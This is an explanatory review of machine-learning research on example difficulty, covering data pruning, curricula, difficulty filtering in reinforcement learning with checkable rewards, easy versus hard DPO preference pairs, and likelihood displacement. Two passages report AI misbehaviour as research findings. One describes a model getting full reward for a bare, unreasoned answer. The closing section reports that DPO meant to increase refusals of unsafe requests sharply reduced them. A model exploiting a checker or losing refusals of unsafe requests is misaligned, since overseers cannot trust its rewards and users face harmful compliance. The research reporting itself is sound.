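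Real image classifiers showed the same switch. Sorscher and colleagues trained a ResNet18 network on parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Keeping the easy pictures worked better when they started with few pictures, but keeping the hard ones worked better when they started with many. On the much larger ImageNet, the best measures of difficulty let them discard about 20% of the pictures with almost no loss in performance. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score generally fails if the developer keeps 30% or less. Sorscher and colleagues did match full training with 10% of CIFAR-10, but they started with a model already trained on a much larger image collection.

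Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the theory to imperfect labels. They prove that, with plentiful data and an accurate ranking of difficulty, it is best to keep hard examples if the labels are excellent and easy ones if the labels are poor. This is because a labeller whose boundary is slightly tilted mislabels only the inputs between that boundary and the true one, and most of those are hard.

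In an ImageNet experiment with labels from an image classifier, keeping the easy examples worked better when the classifier had been trained on 160,000 pictures, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. The same classifier ranked the pictures by difficulty, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better labels from that of a better ranking.

### Order and selection

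In a curriculum, a model sees easy examples first and hard ones later. The claim is that the same examples teach more in one order than in another. The results on data maps and pruning are about selecting examples rather than ordering them, and there a model can do as well or better without some of the examples.

Many curricula start with a small set of examples and gradually add to it, which makes the effect of example order easy to confuse with the effect of the growing set. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) separated the two with a control in which the set grew in the same way but the examples came in random order. Across thousands of orderings on standard benchmarks, the random version did as well as easy-first and hard-first training, or better, so any benefit came from the growing set. Easy-first order did help when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

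A curriculum should help more when a model has to find the answer by trial and error. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It will find the whole solution about once in 100,000 attempts, but if it can practise each step separately, it needs only about ten attempts per step to succeed once. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that a curriculum saves attempts only if its stages together are no harder than the final task, up to a constant factor.

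Some developers also use the idea in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *ZGCM-1* (2026) sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary for nearly a trillion tokens (word pieces). It didn't sort code or mathematics this way, because vocabulary is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The schedule improved the model's predictions of code and mathematics but slightly worsened its predictions of general text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that starting with easy examples made training more stable in small models, but the advantage shrank in larger ones. Researchers have also tried curricula on preference pairs, whose labels are often noisier.

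### Examples that a model cannot learn

Active learning usually favors examples the model is uncertain about, which can make training less effective. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight active-learning methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures. Apart from a slight gain in one case, the methods did no better than choosing examples at random, and some did worse.

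Karamcheti and colleagues traced the failure to questions that the models could not learn to answer, which made up 25 to 30% of the data. Some required reading text in the picture, some required outside knowledge, and some had several right answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The models stayed unsure about these questions, so the selection rules kept choosing them. On a data map, they fall in the hard-to-learn region. Examples from that region were good training data in WinoGrande but nearly useless here.

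When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly such questions, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. But to identify these questions, they had to train on the whole labelled pool, and active learning is meant to avoid labelling all of it. On one of the larger datasets, doubling the training data from half of the pool to all of it added only 2% to accuracy, so no selection rule could have helped much there.

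### Problems that a program can check

In 2025 and 2026, much of the research on difficulty moved to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero if the model always or never succeeds.

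The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the problem gives no signal. When p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.5, 99% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, compared with only 8% when p is 0.01.

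*DAPO* (2025) describes a system that drops problems the model solves on every attempt or on none, and keeps sampling until the rest fill a batch. The system reached the same performance in less training. *Prompt replay* (2026), which reuses the problems with the strongest signal, also sped up early learning, but ordinary training eventually caught up.

Bae, Hong and colleagues tried stricter filters in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts per problem and averaged its scores on five maths benchmarks.

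| Problems kept, by share of attempts that succeeded | Average score |
|---|---|
| All problems | 26.3 |
| More than 0% and less than 100% | 27.3 |
| More than 30% and less than 70% | 30.1 |
| Six filters that removed only hard or only easy problems | 23.8 to 25.9 |

With a seven-billion-parameter model, the 30–70% filter raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. Small differences in these scores mean little, because removing only the problems the model never solved lowered the average to 24.9, even though those problems give GRPO no signal.

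The theory behind the filter is weaker than the results. Bae and colleagues measure the distance from the current policy to the best one as log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β, where β is again the weight of the penalty for drifting. They give p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 0.5, as a lower bound on this distance, but it is only an approximation for large β. When β is 0.1 and p is 0.5, it gives 12.5, while the true distance is 4.3. At that β, the true distance peaks at a p of about 0.1, which favours considerably harder problems.

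In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) got the best results from the hardest problems. Training on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised the accuracy of three models by 34 to 39 points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest tenth. A random tenth came close to the hardest, with gains of 29 to 36 points. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict this. In that study, problems that the model failed in all eight initial attempts helped least, and training without them worked better than training on the full dataset.

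"Hard" means different things in the two papers. The models that Pikus and colleagues used could solve many of the hardest GSM8K problems some of the time. In training, 30 to 40% of the groups of sampled answers to the hardest tenth of problems contained both right and wrong answers, compared with 4 to 8% for the easiest. Both papers' results fit the rule that a problem is useful if the model sometimes solves it.

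But a rare success can teach the wrong lesson. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.6, the highest possible, even if it was a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a model that answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning, and received full reward from the checker.

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Of those it got right at least once during training, about half were still below 10% at the end. The model's correct answers to these problems often rested on faulty reasoning, and training on them changed its parameters in unusual directions. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined the problems and found that the model improved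 on them, but about a third as fast as on other hard problems.

Difficulty is also hard to measure. When Chakma and colleagues picked out the hard problems twice, using 8 to 16 attempts per problem each time, the two sets overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical. They estimate that an overlap of 0.9 would take 242 attempts per problem. A problem's difficulty also changes from one model to another. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), switching models moved 32% of problems to a different category (never, sometimes or always solved). *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) therefore filters its problems again as the model improves. It warns that once a model solves nearly every problem, the checker's mistakes can dominate what is left to learn.

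### When there is no answer key

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points out that these filters assume a reward that is either right or wrong. *QUBRIC* (2026) applied one to open-ended tasks, where each answer is graded against a list of criteria. Keeping tasks with a 20–50% pass rate gave the best scores on the ArenaHard benchmark, but a 40–60% band did better on the PLawBench benchmark, so the best level of difficulty is less clear with this kind of reward.

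Comparisons differ more fundamentally because their labels can be unreliable. In Sorscher's theory, the teacher labels an input right next to the boundary as reliably as one far away, and a maths checker is no less reliable on problems the model solves half the time. In a near-tie, the label is uncertain as well as the model, so a rule that keeps the examples nearest the boundary can fill a dataset with random labels. The green-bean pair is more like a hard maths problem, because experts agree on it.

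Ordinary datasets contain disagreement too. In SNLI, people often disagreed about the examples on which the model had low confidence. SNLI's creators discarded development set examples that had no majority label and treated the majority label as correct for the rest. A majority vote can't settle what to tell the dying father who asks after his brother. If a model keeps ranking the answer that spares him the news above the one the majority chose, it may have failed to learn something, or its ranking may just match the minority's view. Its confidence and variability would look the same in both cases.

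## Do models learn more from easy pairs or from hard ones?

Training on only the easy pairs in a preference dataset has produced higher benchmark scores than training on all the pairs, and so has training on only the hard ones. The most direct conflict is between two papers from 2025. Gao and colleagues discarded the half of UltraFeedback that was hardest for their models. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept only the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback and of three other datasets.

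Both papers rank pairs by essentially the same measure, because under any one model a pair's DPO loss falls as its implicit reward gap rises. Gao and colleagues discard the high-loss, low-gap pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

### Selective DPO

Before filtering any data, Gao and colleagues checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They trained four models of two to nine billion parameters on ten subsets of training data each, and tracked 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs through the 40 runs. A pair's learned step is the point in training after which its implicit reward gap stays above 0.4. A gap of 0.4 gives the preferred answer about a 60% chance of winning. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the models learned the pairs in much the same order whichever subset they trained on.

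Computing the learned step requires checking every pair after every update, so Gao and colleagues used held-out loss instead. They split the dataset in half, trained a copy of the model on each half, and recorded each pair's loss under the copy that had not been trained on it. They did this for three different splits and averaged the results. The average losses correlated with the average learned steps at 0.92 to 0.93.

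Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest loss and trains on them from easiest to hardest. The table compares it with ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B, all pairs | Mistral 7B, easiest half | Llama 3 8B, all pairs | Llama 3 8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
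| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

Training on the easiest half of the data more than doubled Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but halved its accuracy on school maths. Gao and colleagues say accuracy fell because the filter removes many maths pairs, which tend to be difficult, and because the model often gave the right number in a chatty style that the automatic marking rejected. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the maths score back to 28.6%. Models trained with Selective DPO also tend to write longer answers, which inflates their raw win rates.

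The AlpacaEval 2 gains may come partly from tuning, because Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method but took the figures for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper. They also ran a fairer comparison, in which they picked the best learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the easy pairs. Training on the easy pairs still worked better for all four models, both on UltraFeedback and on a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla.

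### Why difficult pairs did harm

Difficult pairs may lower performance because their labels are wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and performance still dropped. They concluded that label noise is not the main cause, but the test is weak evidence for that. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three quarters wrong. And if many of the pairs were near-ties, their labels would be about as random after the reversal as before.

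They also tried a more targeted correction on UltraFeedback, reversing only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM identified as errors. This raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by just 0.4 to 0.6 points, which is better evidence against label noise as the explanation. However, the correction could only fix errors that showed up in ArmoRM's scores.

The pairs near the point where performance began to fall were correctly labelled, but the tasks demanded skill, such as adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues judged two of the three hardest pairs to be mislabelled. In one of these, the task was to say whether one sentence followed from another. The rejected answer was "Yes." and the preferred answer was a gushing passage about how much fun the World Cup would be. In the easiest pairs, this sort of irrelevant chatter is the rejected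 answer, so a model that trains on both gets contradictory lessons.

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs with correct labels to the model's limited capacity. They sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to hard and looked for the share of the data at which the win rate peaked. That share was 64% for a Qwen 2.5 model with three billion parameters, 71% for seven billion and 81% for fourteen billion. Each figure is the top of a curve fitted to ten runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but the share grows with model size, as the capacity explanation predicts.

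A correct label could also mislead a small model. The label on the long sum identifies the right total but doesn't show how to add. If the model can't do the addition, it can learn only from incidental differences between the answers, like their length or tone.

### Wide gaps by an outside measure

Several other papers also favour easy pairs, but they define "easy" as a wide gap in scores from an outside judge or reward model. Gao and colleagues found that such gaps predict held-out loss poorly, so these papers provide separate evidence.

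In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues treated a reward model as an oracle, taking its scores as the true quality of each answer. They compared pairs with wide score gaps (easy) and narrow ones (hard) in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO. The easy pairs consistently gave better results, particularly with smaller models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. Because the oracle gives each answer a single true score, this setup excludes contested pairs.

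Deng and colleagues got similar results without an oracle. They trained a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data, then combined its implicit gaps with the margins of an outside reward model. Their method turns each margin into a probability that the label is right, and merges two such probabilities p and q into

pq / ( pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ).

If both scorers give a pair 0.9, its combined score is 0.99. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.2, the combined score is 0.69, so only pairs with a wide margin from both scorers rank near the top. Training on the top-ranked 10% of UltraFeedback gave AlpacaEval 2 scores 3 to 8 points higher than training on all of it, across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

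Deng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that noisy scores make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose the true margin is 2, so the better answer should win 88% of the time, and noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance. The better answer then wins 98% of the time in half of the cases and 50% in the other half, which averages to 74%. Fitting a model to these labels would give a margin of only about 1. Choosing pairs with wide measured margins raises the estimate again, partly because it selects pairs where the noise favoured the better answer. The two errors may not cancel, and Deng and colleagues recommend regularisation or early stopping to keep the estimate from growing too large.

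Earlier experiments also favored easy pairs. In *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), a model trained with DPO on 20,000 easy pairs from HH-RLHF had an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for one trained on all 80,000 pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) drew 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three ranges of rating gap, and ordinary DPO did best on the pairs with the widest gaps.

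### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues measured difficulty with a strong model that they did not train further, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had already gone through several rounds of DPO. From each of four datasets, they kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward gap and used them to train a two-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, an eight-billion-parameter policy.

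The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Dataset | Total, hardest 10% | Total, random 10% | Total, all pairs | Reasoning, hardest 10% | Reasoning, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
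| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |

The hardest tenth beat a random tenth on every dataset, but the full dataset had a higher total score than the hardest tenth on three of the four. Qi and colleagues report that their subset beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. However, the total and four category scores for each dataset give 20 comparisons, and the subset scored higher in 11 of them, or 55%.

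Even the totals are open to dispute, because they are not plain averages of the four categories. A plain average would put the hardest tenth ahead on three datasets. It scored higher in most of the chat comparisons and all of the safety ones, but lower on reasoning every time, by 22 points on Skywork. On three datasets, its reasoning score was below that of a random tenth as well. The overall result therefore depends on how much weight reasoning gets.

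The policies did better. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, those trained on the hardest tenth of each dataset scored about one point higher than those trained on a random tenth. They also beat policies trained on the full dataset in three cases and tied on UltraFeedback. The one-point gain is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points for a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts, but it appeared on all four datasets. On Skywork, training on a random tenth also beat training on the full dataset, by 1.5 points, so more than half of the apparent benefit of selecting hard pairs there came from training on less data.

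Longer answers explain only part of the result. The selected pairs had longer answers than average, so Qi and colleagues trained another reward model on the tenth of Skywork with the longest answers. Its total score was 73.0%, about a quarter of the way from the random tenth's score to the hardest tenth's.

### Testing the gradient argument

Qi and colleagues justify their rule by the weight each pair gets in DPO's gradient. Among gaps of zero or more, the weight is greatest at zero, so they conclude that pairs with small gaps give the strongest signal. They set negative gaps aside as undesirable because the model prefers the rejected answer in those pairs. But the rule sorts gaps by their signed value, so it ranks a gap of −3 as harder than a gap of 0. If the scoring model disagrees with at least a tenth of the labels, every pair the rule keeps has a gap below zero.

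They also appeal to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predicted winner is. For negative gaps, the two justifications come apart:

| Implicit reward gap | Gradient weight | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A rule based on entropy would choose near-ties, but Qi and colleagues choose the pairs with the most negative gaps, as a rule based on gradient weight would. In most of these pairs, the scoring model rates the rejected response well above the preferred one, and either the model or the label may be wrong. The weights also come from the scoring model's gaps, which differ from those of the model in training, so a pair with a weight of 0.95 under one model may have a weight of 0.3 under the other.

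The experiments therefore provide little evidence about near-ties. They suggest that pairs where a strong model disagrees with the label tend to be more useful than randomly chosen pairs, at least when the aim is a good chat score.

### Pairs of middling influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tried to measure usefulness directly instead of inferring it from a gap. An influence function estimates how much one pair helps a model on a separate validation set. The simple version they used is

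influence = (average gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the pair's loss).

This dot product is positive if training on the pair moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the validation loss, and negative if that direction raises it.

One study trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. During training on the low-influence third, the loss on fresh test pairs rose and the average gap on them turned negative. With the middle third, both improved steadily.

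With the high-influence third, the average gap kept growing, but the loss fell at first and then rose. This can happen if the model widens a few gaps greatly while others shrink. Suppose two test pairs both have gaps of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If one gap grows to 6 and the other falls to −1, the average gap rises from 1 to 2.5, but the average loss doubles to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to a narrow part of the data. They suggest that the validation labels are imperfect, so a pair that matches them too well is not necessarily a good one.

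Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours, even with a one-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two measures that are faster to compute: the model's implicit gap and how much a pair's loss falls after the model trains on the validation set. Their method keeps the pairs in the middle range of both. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts against the same model before preference training.

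| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% filtered by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% filtered by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% in the middle range | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% outside it | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs for the middle range, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. The discarded pairs were less useful than the others, but training on them was still better than no preference training, which would score 50%.

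The implicit gap was positively correlated with influence (0.67) in the one-billion-parameter model, so training on pairs with very low gaps tended to worsen performance on the validation set. This supports Gao and colleagues' decision to discard those pairs, at least when the gap is measured with the model being trained.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a pair's value depends on the model. Pairs selected using GPT-4's scores were useful for Llama but not for Qwen3, and models from the same family shared more of their selected pairs than models from different families. Other results suggest that this dependence is moderate. When Qi and colleagues swapped their scoring model for a Gemma 2 or a Tülu 3 model, the reward model's total changed by only one point. Gao and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model's ranking was somewhat useful to a seven-billion-parameter model,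 though less than the larger model's own. Models seem to agree roughly on which pairs are harder, but to differ in how hard a pair can be before training on it makes them worse.

### When the gap is too wide

A common way to make the gap between two answers as wide as possible is to pair the best of many sampled answers with the worst, going by a reward model's scores. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this works less well as the number of sampled answers grows, even though the gap widens. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 5 answers are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, and the best and worst of 100 are 5.0 apart.

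A likely reason is that the worst of 100 answers is an outlier. It may be garbled or in the wrong language, and the policy would rarely produce it again, so learning to avoid it changes little. The best of 100 may also be an outlier, if the reward model mistakenly scored it too high.

Another way of widening the gap has worked in practice. RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, a set of lecture slides, describes how the developers of the open model Olmo 3 settled on their preference data in late 2025. They added weak models to the pool that wrote the answers and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The slides also describe a simpler recipe, in which a 3-billion-parameter model writes the preferred answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes the rejected one, and nobody judges either. A weak model's answers typically have ordinary faults, like a missed instruction or a muddled explanation,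 which the policy is more likely to share.

### Difficult prompts

A difficult prompt is one that the policy answers badly on every attempt. It doesn't always produce difficult pairs, because two bad answers can still be easy to rank. For example, a small model might write eight wrong proofs of a theorem, one sensible until its last line and another gibberish. Those two proofs form a clear-cut pair, even though the preferred one is wrong.

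Difficulty matters in self-play, where a model generates its own answers and a reward model picks the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. In experiments with DPO, training on the hardest quarter of prompts gave worse results than training on the same number of other prompts. Adding that quarter to the rest of the data brought no improvement, and results kept improving as the prompts became easier.

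The hard maths problems that Pikus and colleagues found so useful for reinforcement learning were ones that their models could sometimes solve. Problems that a model had failed in every initial attempt gave results more like those from self-play. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that three models scored 1, 6 and 11 points lower when trained only on such problems than when trained on the full dataset. The results in both cases probably depend on whether the model can sometimes produce a good answer. If it can't, a preference label only identifies the better of two failed answers.

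### Why the experiments disagree

| Paper | Data and models trained | How it ranks pairs | Pairs kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | UltraFeedback; policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Held-out loss under copies of the same model | Easiest 50% | 10 and 16 points above all pairs on AlpacaEval 2 for the two main models |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Pairs scored by an oracle; reward models, DPO and GRPO policies | Oracle's gap | Widest 20% | Often equal to or better than all pairs |
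| Deng and colleagues | UltraFeedback; Llama, Mistral and Qwen policies | Reward model's margin combined with small models' implicit gaps | Widest 10% | 3 to 8 points above all pairs on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Qi and colleagues | Four datasets; a 2-billion reward model and an 8-billion policy | Implicit gap of a separate, stronger-trained model | Lowest 10% | About 1 point above random on AlpacaEval 2; mixed against all pairs |
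| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback; policies of 0.4 to 8 billion parameters | The model's own gap and its change in loss | Middle 52–64% | 8 to 9 points above all pairs on AlpacaEval prompts for the two largest models |

Some of the disagreement arises because some papers measure the gap with experts' ratings and others with the model's own scores. The green-bean pair, for example, has a gap of 4 in the experts' ratings and −2 in the small model's own scores. It therefore fits both the recommendation to use pairs with wide expert gaps and the recommendation to use pairs with low or negative model gaps.

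Huang and colleagues built a selection rule on this observation. If a reward model's margin is the target, and the policy's implicit gap is where it stands now, the difference shows how much is left to learn. They call it alignment potential:

potential = |reward model's margin| − |policy's implicit gap|.

A pair with a reward margin of 5 and an implicit gap of 0.5 has a potential of 4.5. If the implicit gap is already 5, the potential is zero, and if the margin is only 0.5, the model has little to learn from the pair. Huang and colleagues tested selection by potential on pairs of responses that the models themselves had written to UltraFeedback prompts. Choosing pairs with wide reward margins or with small implicit gaps worked better than choosing the same number at random, and combining the two criteria worked better than either alone. Training on the top 40% of pairs by the combined measure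 scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training on a random selection of the same size, by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B.

The rule uses absolute values because some labels are wrong. In the pair where the reward model favoured the wrong answer by 6.2 and the policy favoured the right one by 5.5, the signed difference is 11.7, about seven times the dataset's average. With absolute values it is 0.7, below average. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to recheck the top 10% of pairs under each version, its judgments matched far more of the labels in the set chosen with absolute values. But the rule also lowers the scores of pairs like the green beans, where the policy is confident and wrong. If experts' scores replaced the reward model's, that pair's potential would be 4 − 2 = 2, instead of the 6 given by the signed difference.

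Label errors also help explain why hard pairs did so much damage in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Pairs with small or negative gaps are more likely to be mislabelled, and the damage was greater on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla data. Even when the labels are correct, training on pairs with very similar answers can make the model less likely to produce the preferred answer, an effect called likelihood displacement. But label errors don't explain why Qi and colleagues got better results from training on the hardest tenth of pairs than on a random tenth on the same dataset.

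The size of the subset may explain more of that. Qi and colleagues found that Selective DPO did no better on AlpacaEval 2 than random selection, but they kept only 10% of the pairs. Gao and colleagues kept 50% and warned that a much smaller share leaves only the simplest examples. The easiest tenth of a dataset may consist largely of pairs in which one answer is obviously worse. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues used held-out loss, so it is unclear whether they tested the same method. The method that Qi and colleagues proposed was also sensitive to subset size. On SHP, its RewardBench total was 62.8% with the hardest 5% of pairs, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 69.9% with 50%.

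Larger models can use harder pairs, according to both Gao and colleagues and Wibisono and colleagues. But size doesn't explain why the two opposed papers disagree, since both trained policies of about eight billion parameters. The policies' starting points may matter more. Gao and colleagues' Llama 3 model won only 4.6% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before preference training, then gained 11 points from ordinary DPO. A model at that stage has a lot to learn about the basic style of a good answer, and it can learn this well from easy pairs.

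Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard also depend partly on tone, layout and length, because a language model judges the answers. Selective DPO made its largest gains on these benchmarks but lost accuracy on GSM8K with all four models that Gao and colleagues tested. Training on hard pairs didn't preserve reasoning either, as the RewardBench scores show. A strong scoring model probably ranks most maths pairs correctly by a wide margin, so a rule that keeps only pairs with small gaps discards them as too easy. A small model gets many of the same pairs wrong, and a rule that drops pairs with high losses then removes them as too hard.

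The evidence for easy pairs is stronger overall. It comes from several research groups using different measures, and the gains are several times larger than the one-point advantage that the hardest tenth of pairs had over a random tenth. But most of it is about making a modest-sized, weakly trained model better at chat. The most reliable advice for such a model is to avoid pairs that it ranks badly wrong, unless someone has checked the labels, and to prefer pairs that an outside scorer separates clearly but the model doesn't yet.

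### Selection or order

Selective DPO trains on easy pairs, ordered from easiest to hardest, so either the selection or the ordering could have produced the gains. Gao and colleagues tested this by shuffling the selected pairs, and the shuffled version did about as well. When they sorted the full dataset from easy to hard, performance rose at first, then fell as training reached the difficult pairs. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch didn't prevent the fall, so forgetting the easy pairs wasn't the only cause.

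Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of order alone using CurriDPO, which trains on the easier pairs first. With pairs ranked by GPT-4's scores, Llama 3.1 8B won 75.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts, compared with 78.4% for ordinary training on the same data. Ranking by a reward model's scores gave 74.3%. On Qwen3 8B, both versions also did slightly worse than ordinary training on these prompts, though they did better on Arena-Hard. The original CurriDPO paper reported clear improvements, but it also used several pairs per prompt and updated the reference model between stages, and either change could have helped by itself.

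## Why can near-ties harm training, and can they still be used?

The label on a near-tie is close to a coin toss, so a single label pushes the model in an almost random direction. Even when the label is right, DPO can make the model less likely to give either answer if the two have a lot in common. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is a common explanation for the harm near-ties do, but it probably accounts for only part of it.

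### How both probabilities can fall

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the winning and losing answers. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.14 if training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The gap, and therefore the loss, is the same if training halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to an eighth of what it was, but in that case the model has shifted probability to answers outside the comparison.

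Let g⁺ be the gradient of log π(y⁺|x), the direction in which the parameters must move to make the winning answer more likely, and let g⁻ be the same for the losing answer. A DPO update on one pair moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so the winner's log-probability changes in proportion to

g⁺ · (g⁺ − g⁻) = ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻.

The first term comes from pushing the winner up. The second comes from pushing the loser down, which also lowers anything that resembles it. If the overlap g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖², the winner becomes less likely. The loss keeps falling even then, because the gap grows in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes the same two opposing terms and studies losses that set the two pushes separately.

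Training a model to favour one of two similar answers can move probability to an opposite answer. Suppose a model answers a question with one word and represents each word only by how negative it is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". It can favour "No" over "Never" only by becoming less negative. A shift of one unit lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

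| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Probability after | 53% | 1% | 46% |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model answers "Yes" almost half the time.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in real models trained on one prompt at a time (*Unintentional Unalignment*). When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The effect can also be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as "yes".

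For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

The model predicts each token of an answer from an internal list of numbers, and S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of these lists for the two answers. The formula has the same two terms as the one above, with the signs reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. Razin and colleagues tested this by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

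### Teaching a model to refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself, labelled refusals as better than compliant answers, and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

After DPO, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on new requests. In most pairs, training had made one refusal less likely and, as a side effect, made the other less likely too.

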